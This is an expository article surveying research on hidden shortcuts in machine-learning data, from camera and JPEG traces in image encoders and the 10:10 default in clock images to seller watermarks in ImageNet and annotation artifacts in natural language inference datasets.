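A lens bends different colours of light by slightly different amounts, so the green part of a picture may come out a little smaller than the red and blue parts. This produces colour fringes that point towards the picture's centre. Many lenses also darken the corners (vignetting).

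Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2021), in *Dissecting Image Crops*, divided Flickr photographs into 16 cells and trained a network to tell which cell a small patch came from. It was right about 21% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing, and did best on detailed patches with visible color fringes. Accuracy rose when the researchers slightly shrank the green part of the test pictures, which confirms that the network used the fringes. Accuracy also rose when they darkened the corners.

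They then built a larger network to detect cropped photographs. It was right 86% of the time, while 16 people who judged a sample of the pictures averaged 67%. Framing habits explain part of this, since half a face at the edge suggests a crop. But a version given only small patches still scored 77%.

These marks depend on a patch's position in the picture rather than on the subject.

### Settings that follow the subject

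Sports photographers often work far from the action and use very long lenses. Canon's *Why Is a Super Telephoto Lens Necessary for Sports Photography?* adds that these lenses blur the background, which makes the athlete stand out. Wedding photographers often open the aperture wide, which lets in more light and also blurs the background. Photographers need a short exposure for birds in flight but can use a long one for a kitchen, because it doesn't move. Cameras usually store these choices in the file as Exif data, but they also affect the pixels, for instance through blur and noise.

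Websites then process the files differently. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, saves space by discarding fine detail. A quality setting controls how much it discards, and another controls whether it stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness. *Are Social Networks Watermarking Us or Are We (Unawarely) Watermarking Ourself?* (2020) found that Flickr did not compress uploads, while ten other networks compressed ordinary photographs by more than half on average. *A Classification Engine for Image Ballistics of Social Data* (2016) used the changes that ten platforms make to uploads as evidence of a picture's history. If most pictures in a category come from one site, they may all carry that site's compression.

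### What encoders retain

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether 47 image encoders retain information about how a picture was taken and processed. They re-saved each ImageNet picture with one of six JPEG settings, chosen at random, and trained a simple classifier to identify the setting from the encoder's output. With the best CLIP-style models, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. It was also right more than 80% of the time about which of three levels of sharpening or resizing the researchers had applied. Some networks trained on ImageNet's labels also retained a lot of this information. Encoders trained on pictures alone, such as DINO, generally retained the least.

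Camera settings are harder to test because the subject of a photograph can reveal them. Night photographs, for example, need a high light sensitivity, so an encoder that only recognised darkness would seem to have detected the setting. To hide the subject, the researchers masked the central 95% of each of the 356,459 Flickr photographs they had collected with Exif data. They also limited each photographer to ten pictures a month, because one person can take many pictures with similar settings. The web account of *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* gives the example of a wedding photographer who takes 1,000 in a day.

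From the remaining border, the classifier could correctly identify the camera's maker, out of nine companies, more than 20% of the time with every CLIP-style encoder and more than 30% with some. Guessing would give 11%. CLIP-style models still led on most settings when Ramos and colleagues gave every encoder the same crop, but the gaps between the types of encoder were narrower than in an earlier version of the test. That version had suggested that encoders like DINO retained almost nothing about the camera, but the encoders had cropped the pictures differently.

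To test whether the traces affect recognition, the researchers assigned each test picture the most common category among the training pictures with the most similar encoder outputs. In one arrangement, only training pictures of the correct category had the same JPEG setting as the test picture. In the other, only training pictures of the wrong categories did. CLIP-style models did much better in the first arrangement than in the second, while DINO-style encoders were barely affected.

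In an example from Ramos and colleagues, four of a picture's ten closest matches were in the right category when every picture had the same compression setting, compared with eight in the helpful arrangement and two in the harmful one. But when settings were assigned at random, accuracy across the whole test was only slightly lower than with identical settings. Compression at these levels does little harm unless it happens to correlate with the categories.

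Differences between cameras had a similar effect. The team photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They then tested whether each encoder could match one photograph to its counterpart in a collection. Some encoders did this almost perfectly when the rest of the collection came from the same type of camera as the counterpart. One of these encoders scored below 85% when the rest came from the same type of camera as the first photograph.

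### Tying compression to categories

Ramos and colleagues could not say where this sensitivity came from. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, tested the idea that encoders learn the traces because they help to predict labels and captions. They first measured how closely JPEG settings go with categories in ImageNet, using a statistic called Cramér's V:

*V* = √( χ² / [*N* × (*k* − 1)] )

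Here χ² measures how far the count of each combination of category and setting departs from the count expected if the two were unrelated. *N* is the number of pictures, and *k* is the smaller of the number of categories and the number of settings. A *V* of 0 means that knowing the category doesn't help guess the setting. If there are more categories than settings, a *V* of 1 means that the category determines the setting.

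*V* was 0.047 for ImageNet-1k and 0.067 for ImageNet-21k, the full collection. Both values are low, and part of each is probably due to chance. Because each category has a limited number of pictures, this formula would give about 0.03 for ImageNet-1k and 0.04 for ImageNet-21k even if settings and categories were unrelated. After allowing for this, the link between settings and categories is still stronger in ImageNet-21k.

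Networks trained on ImageNet-21k also retained more traces than networks of the same four designs trained on ImageNet-1k, and changes in compression disrupted their recognition more. This fits the explanation, but ImageNet-21k has about ten times as many pictures and far more categories, either of which might contribute to the difference.

The researchers therefore created links of known strength. They defined 22 JPEG settings, combining eleven quality levels with two ways of storing colour, and assigned one at random to each ImageNet-1k category. They gave each training picture its category's setting with probability *p* and a random setting otherwise. *V* is then roughly equal to *p*, so the natural link in ImageNet-1k is about as strong as the one produced by a *p* of 5%. At 100%, the setting alone would narrow the choice from 1,000 categories to about 45.

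When *p* was zero, the JPEG setting was almost impossible to infer from the trained network's output. As *p* rose, the setting became easier to infer, and compression disrupted recognition more. Resizing, the camera's maker and its aperture also became easier to infer, although the researchers had tied none of these to the categories. The network had evidently become more sensitive to fine pixel detail in general.

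Accuracy on ordinary test pictures hardly changed when *p* was low, but fell considerably when it was high. Accuracy rose on test pictures compressed by the same rule as the training pictures. A developer who split such a collection at random into training and test sets would therefore have seen the score improve while the network got worse at recognising objects.

Stojnić and colleagues also found that, with the original ImageNet pictures, information about compression built up in the network's early layers and faded in the later ones. When they strongly tied compression settings to image categories, this information kept increasing through the last layer. They got similar results with two other network designs, and when they tied categories to image size instead of compression.

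This is good evidence that a link between settings and categories makes a network sensitive to the settings, because the researchers changed the link while keeping the photographs and labels the same. It doesn't show that compression does much damage in ordinary ImageNet training, where the natural link is much weaker than the ones that clearly reduced accuracy.

### Camera settings and captions

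About 40 million pictures in Re-LAION-2B, a revised release of the LAION web collection, come with Exif data. Stojnić and colleagues used a program to sort the pictures' captions into 6,238 topics and found that camera settings differed between topics. Football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Pictures of weddings and eyewear differed in aperture, and pictures of birds and kitchens differed in exposure time.

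The researchers then selected three sets of 6.4 million pictures, each with a different link between the topic and the combination of camera maker, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity.

| Link | Cramér's *V* | How the researchers selected pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 0.396 | From the 40 most common topics for each combination of settings |
| Natural | 0.255 | At random |
| Weaker | 0.166 | Equally from all topics for each combination of settings |

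They trained new CLIP-style models on each set. Image traces consistently disturbed recognition more in models trained on data with the stronger link, and tended to disturb it less in models trained on data with the weaker link. The weaker-link models were also the best at recognising objects and the stronger-link models the worst, which may be partly because the selection also changed how often each topic appeared.

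The results were inconclusive on how well a classifier could read the camera settings from the models' outputs. Stojnić and colleagues consider how much the settings disturb recognition the more important measure. But if the models had learned the settings as cues, the settings should have become easier to read, as they did in the JPEG experiment. The evidence that the link itself causes the sensitivity is therefore weaker for camera settings than for compression.

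### Reducing the traces

Developers often alter training pictures at random so that a network learns to ignore the differences. Ramos and colleagues suspected that this was why DINO-style encoders, which are trained with strong changes to colour and sharpness, retained so few traces of processing and of the camera. They trained CLIP-style models with and without such changes. The changes greatly reduced traces of processing but had a smaller and less consistent effect on traces of the camera. They can't be the only factor, because SigLIP, another CLIP-style model, was trained without them and still retains relatively little information about compression.

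Stojnić and colleagues tested several changes on a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet-1k. Blurring pictures reduced traces of processing but had little effect on traces of the camera. Combining blur, greyscale and random colour changes reduced both.

Their second remedy adds a layer to a finished encoder, so it suits models that are too expensive to retrain. The researchers first train a classifier to identify the JPEG setting from the layer's output. They then adjust the layer to make the classifier's predictions as uninformative as possible, while keeping the layer's output close to the encoder's. They repeat these two steps ten times.

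The table shows the results of both remedies on ResNet-50. The first three columns give the accuracy of a classifier predicting each trace from the network's output, so lower is better. The last two give the difference, in percentage points, between the helpful and harmful arrangements in the tests devised by Ramos and colleagues.

| Remedy | JPEG setting | Resizing | Camera maker | Objects recognised | JPEG gap | Camera gap |
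|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 63.4% | 23.8% | 78.2% | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Altered training pictures | 30.7% | 53.1% | 21.4% | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 56.1% | 19.4% | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7% | 46.9% | 18.9% | 76.5% | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Guessing | 16.7% | 33.3% | 11.1% | | | |

The added layer learned only from JPEG settings, but it also reduced traces of resizing and of the camera's maker. Stojnić and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on visible shortcuts, where weakening one strengthened others. Traces of cameras and compression may behave differently because they all depend on similar pixel detail.

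The two remedies together lowered this network's object recognition accuracy by 1.7 points. On widely used encoders such as CLIP, the added layer left accuracy unchanged or improved it slightly.

Altering the training pictures also helped with unusual images. ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches rose from 26.4% to 30.0%, although training on greyscale pictures might help with sketches regardless of the traces. The added layer is better evidence that the traces themselves were a problem, because it targeted only compression. It often improved the most sensitive encoders on sketches and other unusual pictures, but sometimes made DINOv2, which had few traces to remove, slightly worse.

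### Detecting generated images

Sensitivity to fine pixel detail can help a network tell photographs from AI-generated images. Stojnić and colleagues tested this with the networks from their JPEG experiment, labelling each image as real or generated according to its closest match among known examples. The network trained on ordinary ImageNet averaged 57.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Networks trained with a *p* of 50% or 100% did better.

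However, the real and generated images in the test collections may be compressed differently. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found in *Fake or JPEG?* that many such collections combine JPEG photographs with generated images in PNG, a lossless format. These include the benchmark whose method Stojnić and colleagues followed. A network sensitive to compression could do well on that benchmark partly by separating the file formats. In a collection examined in *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), the JPEG header alone was enough to separate real faces from generated ones.

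Grommelt and colleagues showed that detectors learn JPEG compression as a cue. They trained one on JPEG photographs and uncompressed generated images, then tested it on real portraits that had never been compressed. It classified 80% of them as real, rising to 95% after light JPEG compression and 100% after heavy compression. Only the compression had changed, so the detector must have been using compression as evidence of a photograph.

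In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) trained detectors with compression applied only to the real images or only to the generated ones. The detectors tended to classify compressed images as whichever kind had been compressed in training. The researchers also tested six published detectors, and all showed some bias from ordinary processing such as compression, resizing or rotation.

Some of the best detectors seem to rely instead on broad and medium-scale patterns, which survive compression much better than fine detail does. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) used a diffusion model, a common type of image generator, to recreate real photographs with almost identical content. They found that detectors built on large image encoders responded mainly to differences in these patterns. Their best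 unmodified encoder was the largest version of DINOv3, with an average AUC of 0.988, compared with 0.849 for OpenCLIP.

DINOv3's lead is hard to explain by sensitivity to camera and compression traces, because earlier DINO models were among the encoders least sensitive to them. Model size may account for some of the lead. The ranking also depends on the detection method. *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) found CLIP clearly better than DINOv2 and DINOv3, while *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that results now favour the DINO models.

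Generated images may carry camera and compression traces too. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network only on images from the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same JPEG settings. A classifier could still identify the JPEG setting of new pictures from the network's output 29.9% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. They suggest that Stable Diffusion had learned to imitate the traces that go with each subject in its training photographs. Alternatively, the network may never have learned to ignore compression, because all the pictures it trained on were compressed the same way.

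## Product photography: watches at 10:10, seller watermarks and stock scenes

Product photographs follow stricter conventions than most photographs. Sellers usually put the product on a plain background to keep attention on it. They set a watch to ten past ten, fill a wine glass only part way, and often print their company's name across the picture. A plain background removes scenery that a model could use as a cue, but the way sellers arrange the product can be just as regular.

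### How watches came to show 10:10

*Why Watches in Ads Are Always Set to 10:10*, from The Naked Watchmaker, reports that 97 of Amazon's 100 best-selling men's dress watches showed 10:10. At 10:10, the hands are nearly symmetrical and frame the maker's name, which usually sits below the 12. Timex sets its watches to exactly 10:09:36 and Rolex to 10:10:31, according to *At 10:10, a Watch Smiles*, a 2008 post on kottke.org.

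An older convention, 8:20, is also symmetrical and leaves the name clear, but the hands point down. Karim, Lützenkirchen and colleagues (2017), in *Why Is 10 Past 10 the Default Setting for Clocks and Watches*, report that advertisements almost always used 8:20 in the 1920s and 1930s, and that 10:10 has been usual since the 1950s. According to the blog post, Hamilton's advertisements were using 10:10 by 1926, so the two conventions probably overlapped for decades.

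The usual explanation for photographing watches at 10:10 is that the hands look like a smile, while at 8:20 they look like a frown. To test this, Karim and colleagues photographed 20 watches on a white background, each at 10:10, 8:20 and a time they considered neutral, 11:30. They asked 46 people how much pleasure each picture gave them and how likely they were to buy the watch. Pictures at 10:10 gave significantly more pleasure than the other two, and the effect was stronger in women. The 10:10 pictures also raised the intention to buy compared with 11:30, although on average people still didn't want to buy the watches. None of the participants noticed that the watches showed only three different times.

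In a second experiment, 23 people compared watches with drawings of faces. They rated 10:10 as much more like a smiling face than the other times, and 8:20 as much more like a sad face. But in the first experiment 8:20 did no worse than 11:30, so the frown had no measurable effect. Karim and colleagues accept that people may simply prefer lines that point upwards. Familiarity could also explain the result, since the participants had presumably seen 10:10 in advertisements all their lives.

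### Asking 52 generators for another time

The smile theory affects text-to-image models because sellers act on it, whether or not it is right. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) measured how strongly these models favour the pose and what it takes to get another one. Cazzaniga tested 52 models in October 2026 on Magnific, a commercial platform that gives access to many companies' image generators.

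Every prompt asked for three identical clocks in a row. They were wristwatches, wall clocks or alarm clocks, and the prompt always described their design, including a short hour hand and a long minute hand. Only the request about the time varied:

- The first version mentioned no time.
- The second gave the times in digits: 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, in an order that changed between rounds.
- The third described the hands in words. For 2:35, the hour hand pointed seven twelfths of the way from the 2 to the 3, and the minute hand pointed at the 7.
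- The fourth used the same words and attached a simple drawing of three dials with the hands in the right places.

All 52 models received the first version. The 20 that Cazzaniga had classed as current beforehand received all four versions, three times for each kind of clock, except that two of them couldn't accept a drawing.

Two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, read each picture separately and reported where each hand pointed. Neither was given the name of the image generator, the prompt or the purpose of the test. Under Cazzaniga's rules, a clock was right if the minute hand was within five minutes of its target and the hour hand within 0.6 of an hour. The two readers agreed on 96.0% of the clocks. A third model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, read the pictures they disagreed on, and Cazzaniga settled the few that remained.

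When no time was requested, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the 276 pictures. Any time from about 10:06 to 10:14 counted as 10:10. Clocks set at random would fall in that range only about 1% of the time. The table gives the results for the 20 current models.

| Request | All three clocks right | All three at 10:10 | Single clocks at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time | | 69% | 74% |
| Digits | 34% | 21% | 25% |
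| Hands in words | 30% | 18% | 22% |
| Words and drawn dials | 75% | 2% | 5% |

A clock showing 10:10 is a good answer to the first request, which doesn't specify a time, but an error in the second, which does. In the second, a quarter of the clocks still showed 10:10, 43% showed the right time, and most of the rest showed some other wrong time. So specifying the time made 10:10 less common, but many of the clocks that moved away from it were still wrong.

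Describing the hands in words did no better than the digits, with a difference of −4 percentage points (95% interval −10 to +1). Among the models that could use the drawing, adding it raised the share of fully correct pictures by 37 points over the digits (95% interval 28 to 45). The drawing's advantage was larger under stricter tolerances, with 19% of pictures right for digits, 17% for words and 69% with the drawing.

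Cazzaniga repeated the test with twice as many rounds on Higgsfield, a second platform that offered twelve of the models. The models got 54% of the pictures right with digits, 50% with words and 81% with the drawing, within five points of their results on Magnific.

The drawing may have helped through its flat, simple style as well as the hand angles it showed. Some models copied both, and a simple dial may be easier to draw correctly or to read. Attaching the same drawing without hands would separate the two effects, but Cazzaniga left that for later work.

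### Strong defaults and obedient models

The models differ greatly, which the averages don't show. The next table covers eleven of the current models on Magnific. The first column of numbers shows how many of 27 clocks were at 10:10 when the prompt gave no time. Each of the other columns shows how many of nine pictures had all three clocks right.

| Model | At 10:10, no time given | Digits | Words | Words and drawing |
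|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Flare | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 22 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Qwen Image 3.0 Pro | 27 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Flux.3 Image | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 24 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Krea 2 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

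The two GPT models drew every requested time correctly, and did so again in all their pictures on Higgsfield. A model that learns from photographs can therefore avoid the 10:10 default, although the test can't show what OpenAI did differently.

Models that default to 10:10, the time sellers habitually show on watches, aren't always worse at drawing other times. Seedream 5 Pro set 24 of 27 clocks to 10:10 when the prompt didn't specify a time, but got every picture right when given the digits. Ideogram 4.5 rarely defaulted to 10:10, yet never got a whole picture right from text alone.

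In an earlier trial with a different prompt, six pictures showed the requested time as text, for example in a watch's date window, while the hands stayed at 10:10. Cazzaniga suggests that these models processed the time as a string of characters but couldn't convert it into hand positions.

### Giving a model the angles

Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues studied older models and tried to supply the missing conversion in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026). They requested many different times and recorded what each model drew. Ten past ten was the most common result for Stable Diffusion 3.5 (33.7% of readable clocks), Flux.1 (26.2%), Flux.2 (48.0%) and Google's Nano Banana (47.0%, from only 100 pictures).

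They then scored four models on 48 quarter-hour times, such as 7:15, in 20 styles each. A clock counted as right if both hands were within 6 degrees of their targets, which is one minute for the minute hand. Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1 all scored below 1%. A clock set to a random minute in the 12-hour cycle would pass about 0.4% of the time, so the requested time had almost no useful effect on the hands. Cazzaniga's tolerance for the minute hand was five times as wide, so the two studies' accuracy figures aren't comparable.

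The researchers' solution was to give the model the angles directly. For *h* hours and *m* minutes, with 12 o'clock counted as zero hours, the hands stand at

θ<sub>hour</sub> = 360° × (*h* + *m*/60) / 12

θ<sub>minute</sub> = 360° × *m*/60

clockwise from the top. At 7:15 this gives 217.5° and 90°. Angles of 1° and 359° are far apart as numbers but almost identical as directions, so the researchers represented each angle by its sine and cosine, which are close together for both. A small network turned these values into two artificial words, one for each hand, and placed them in the prompt.

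They added this to Stable Diffusion 2.1 and trained it on 10,406 pictures of clocks covering nearly every minute of the dial. In most of the training examples, they restricted each artificial word's influence to the part of the picture showing its hand, or at least to the clock. A second stage of training discouraged the model from swapping the hands.

Accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on whether GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 or a specialised clock-reading network read the clocks. Human readers judged 75.3% of a smaller sample correct. When the researchers entered the angles as plain numbers, accuracy stayed below 1%. It was about 10% when they didn't restrict where each word had influence, so the model needed help both with the angles themselves and with matching each one to a hand. Results varied a lot between training runs, mainly in how often the model swapped the hands.

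The researchers gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 extra training on clock pictures with the times written as ordinary text. Ten past ten was rarer than the average time in this training set, but accuracy still stayed below 1%. Better-balanced pictures were therefore not enough to teach the model what "7:15" looks like, at least with this fairly light form of training. The accuracy figure doesn't show whether the model's wrong clocks still clustered at 10:10.

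### Full glasses and cut pizzas

Photographs rarely show a wine glass full to the brim, because people don't normally serve wine that way. Cazzaniga names the full wine glass as another well-known case in which written instructions sometimes fail to override an image generator's default, but gives no failure rate. Failures are harder to measure with wine glasses than with clocks, because someone has to decide how much wine counts as full.

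Güzelant and colleagues measured something similar with round foods. They asked for a pizza or pie with only a given percentage left. The four older models usually drew the whole thing or a conventional slice. Their images came within 10 percentage points of the requested amount about 20% of the time, roughly what guessing would give, and the amount drawn had practically no correlation with the amount requested.

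Accuracy rose to 89.5% when the angles of the cut were supplied as artificial words, and it was 88.8% for kinds of object that the model hadn't seen in this training. The same model family could therefore draw unusual portions once it had a usable description of them. Wine in a glass would need a description based on height instead of angles, which the experiment didn't include.

### Models that read clocks

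Vision-language models can have the same bias. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) tested 18 models on pictures of clocks, rulers, gauges and other instruments. It excluded real photographs of clocks showing 10:10, so any answer of 10:10 for a real clock photograph was wrong.

| Model | Answered "10:10", real photographs | Answered "10:10", computer-made clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.9% | 50.7% |
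| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.7% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5 | 20.3% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Llama 4 Scout escaped the bias but still read clocks poorly. It got only 8.2% of the test's real dials right, a group that included clocks and other instruments with pointers, so it must have made other mistakes. The two Qwen models have image encoders of the same size, but the one with the larger language model gave the stock answer three times as often. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* suggests that a larger language model sometimes strengthens the bias toward expected answers without improving perception of the image.

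Models that read clocks can also learn other conventions of clock design. In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, Fu, González and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1 on computer-made clocks. Its average error was about 4 minutes on ordinary clocks, 23 minutes on clocks with distorted faces, and 62 minutes on clocks with thin hands tipped with arrowheads. It confused one hand with another in about a third of the clocks with altered hands. The researchers think it had learned to rely on thickness to tell the hands apart.

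AI models also read the clocks in Cazzaniga's pictures, so a bias toward 10:10 in those models could in principle have inflated the results. It can't have inflated them by much, because the same models read only 5% of clocks as 10:10 when the prompt included a drawing, compared with 74% when it gave no time. Asking for the position of each hand instead of the time probably also reduced the bias.

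### Tracing the default to training pictures

Neither Cazzaniga nor Güzelant and colleagues examined their generators' training data, so their studies don't trace the default to particular pictures. Cazzaniga calls the training data a plausible but untested explanation. It is hard to think of another reason why so many companies' models would default to the same time. But we don't know how strong the link is, or how common 10:10 has to be in the training data before a model defaults to it.

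The first thing needed is a count of the times shown in a large training set, but nobody seems to have published one. Fu and colleagues describe clock pictures on the web as highly biased towards times such as 10:10, but support this with a few examples from an internet search. The 97 watches on Amazon are a proper count, but of a shop's listings rather than a training set.

Yang, Xie and Zisserman (2021), in *It's About Time*, labelled the times on more than 3,000 clock pictures from COCO and OpenImages. They used the labels to test their specialised clock-reading model, which Güzelant and colleagues later used. It gave the right time, to within a minute, for 80.4% of the COCO pictures and 77.3% of those from OpenImages. Anyone could also use the labels to count how many of the clocks show 10:10. The resulting share would probably be lower than on the web as a whole, because both collections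 draw heavily on Flickr, while watch advertisements appear on shopping sites.

A count should also include the captions, because a generator can learn what "2:35" looks like only from pictures whose text gives the time. Shops have no reason to mention the time when they describe a watch. If captions that give the time are rare, that would help explain why generators fail to draw even times that appear in many photographs.

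Proving the cause would take an experiment like the one that linked JPEG settings to ImageNet's categories. Someone could train the same generator on several versions of a collection, each with a different share of clocks set to 10:10, and check whether the time it shows by default changes with that share.

The closest existing result is in *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, which further trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on computer-generated images of instruments, with clock times spread evenly around the dial. The model's share of "10:10" answers on real photographs fell from 23.7% to 3.4%. Varied examples can evidently reduce the bias, but they might do so whatever its cause, by teaching the model to read clocks.

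### Sellers' watermarks

Many of the training pictures in ImageNet's "carton" category, which covers cardboard boxes, have Chinese characters across the middle. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that these watermarks name carton factories or people to contact there. The manufacturers had put their sales pictures online, and ImageNet's makers collected them with the watermarks.

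Other researchers had already found that VGG16, an older image classifier, used the characters to recognise cartons, as *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) recounts. Many carton pictures also have a web address or a date in the bottom right corner.

None of the carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set have the watermark, so for once the ordinary test showed signs of the problem. ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of the cartons, compared with 76% of all pictures. To test the cue directly, Li and colleagues printed transparent Chinese characters across every validation picture. The characters meant "shortcut" instead of naming a factory, because the models responded to a watermark whatever its wording.

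ResNet-50 now recognised 88% of the cartons, but its accuracy over all 1,000 categories fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Across the models tested, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. Larger models and those trained on more data generally lost less, but all were affected. Versions of CLIP lost 3.6 to 4.9 points overall, while their accuracy on cartons rose by 12 to 16 points. LAION, which was used to train some of them, also contains watermarked cartons. Using a much larger dataset doesn't remove a habit such as watermarking if the same sellers supply the pictures.

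ResNet-50 lost 26.7 percentage points of accuracy, but the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so most of the loss probably didn't come from calling everything a carton. Some of the rest may come from the lettering covering the object. *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023) showed that other categories also respond to the characters, by adding random strings of characters to 998 pictures and checking, in 20 networks trained on ImageNet, which of the 1,000 category scores changed consistently.

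Latin letters mostly raised the scores of categories that involve text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Chinese characters raised the score of "carton", but also those of "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". Those other products may have come from similar sellers, although Bykov and colleagues didn't count watermarks in each category. Chinese characters also lowered some other scores. In GoogLeNet, the worst affected network, 285 of the 1,000 category scores were sensitive to them.

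Lettering can also mislead CLIP by naming the wrong object. *SwordBench* (2026) printed category names, such as "church", over pictures of other things. This lowered the accuracy of CLIP and SigLIP for some combinations but had no effect on DINOv2, which learns from pictures without text. The meaning of the word probably matters here, whereas the carton watermark worked regardless of its wording.

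A watermark can become a cue for a category even if only a minority of its pictures have one. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) recounts that 15% to 20% of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, an older photo collection, had a watermark, and that classifiers used it to recognise horses. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) tested the effect of the share of watermarked pictures by training networks to tell horses from zebras, using pictures in which a watermark was correlated with zebras.

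When a quarter of the pictures had the watermark, it ranked on average between second and third among twelve parts of the picture in its influence on the network's answer. Yet accuracy differed by only 3.6% between test pictures with and without it. As the share of pictures with the watermark rose, the difference grew to 50%. By then the network called every picture with a watermark a zebra and every other picture a horse.

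## Annotators who write examples

The workers who checked pictures for ImageNet could only accept or reject existing photographs, but workers for many language datasets write the examples themselves. The ways they save time can reveal the answers.

Researchers have studied this most closely in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A worker receives a sentence (the premise) and writes three others (the hypotheses): one that must be true given the premise (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one that must be false (contradiction). A model later receives the premise and one hypothesis and has to choose the label.

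Two large collections made this way are SNLI, whose premises are captions of Flickr photographs, and MultiNLI, whose premises come from ten genres of English. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SNLI with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

| Label | Hypothesis | What the worker did |
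|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Left out details |
| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Added a purpose |
| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Added "not" |

Each of these tricks is quick and works for almost any premise. Replacing "dog" with "animal" gives a true sentence, captions rarely mention anyone's purpose, and "not" makes most true statements false. A worker paid per item therefore has good reason to keep using the same tricks. Each resulting sentence is a good example, but across thousands of them "not" becomes a sign of contradiction regardless of the premise.

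### Guessing the label from half the example

Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each hypothesis, without the premise. It still labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, and 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%. The researchers called the patterns behind this result annotation artifacts.

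Some single words are very strong cues to the label. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) counted words in about 134,000 SNLI hypotheses and found that 93% of the uses of "Nobody" were in contradictions. The three labels are about equally common, so the word multiplies the odds of a contradiction by about 27. But "Nobody" appeared only 592 times, so the classifier must have combined many cues.

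Some other cues are less obvious than negation. "Sleeping" signals contradiction because it rules out nearly anything else a person in a photograph might be doing. "Cat" does too, probably because many of the original photographs show dogs. Length is also a cue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks are neutral.

The workers may have picked up some of these habits from their instructions. SNLI's guidelines used the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailment. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI. The example of a neutral hypothesis added a purpose, "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues think this example primed the workers, but they had no comparison group that hadn't seen it.

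### Patterns copied from the instructions

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for such copying in 14 datasets, most of them for question answering. The instructions given to workers contained about eight examples on average. The researchers identified the most common pattern of words in each set of instructions, such as "What is the name". On average, this pattern appeared in 73% of the examples in the instructions and 61% of the examples the workers wrote.

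For one dataset, workers wrote questions about how long events last. All three examples in the instructions used "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions, although workers could have written "for how much time" or "what is the duration of". For two of the datasets, the researchers also compared questions written with and without examples. The usual pattern was much rarer without the examples, which is good evidence that workers were copying them.

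Copying of this kind limits what a model trains on, but it doesn't reveal the answer, since "how long" can precede any length of time. Using seven of the datasets, Parmar and colleagues trained models on only the questions that followed the pattern. The smaller models scored an average of 55.9 on test questions with the pattern and 42.2 on those without. When they trained on all the questions, they scored 56.4 and 52.4, and the gap was smaller still for larger models. Including a minority of differently worded questions therefore closed most of the gap.

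### Recognising the writer

Workers also have their own habits, and a few people often write most of a dataset. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested whether this matters for MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. One of OpenBookQA's 84 writers wrote 24% of its questions. The researchers used BERT, a 2018 language model that developers train further for particular tasks.

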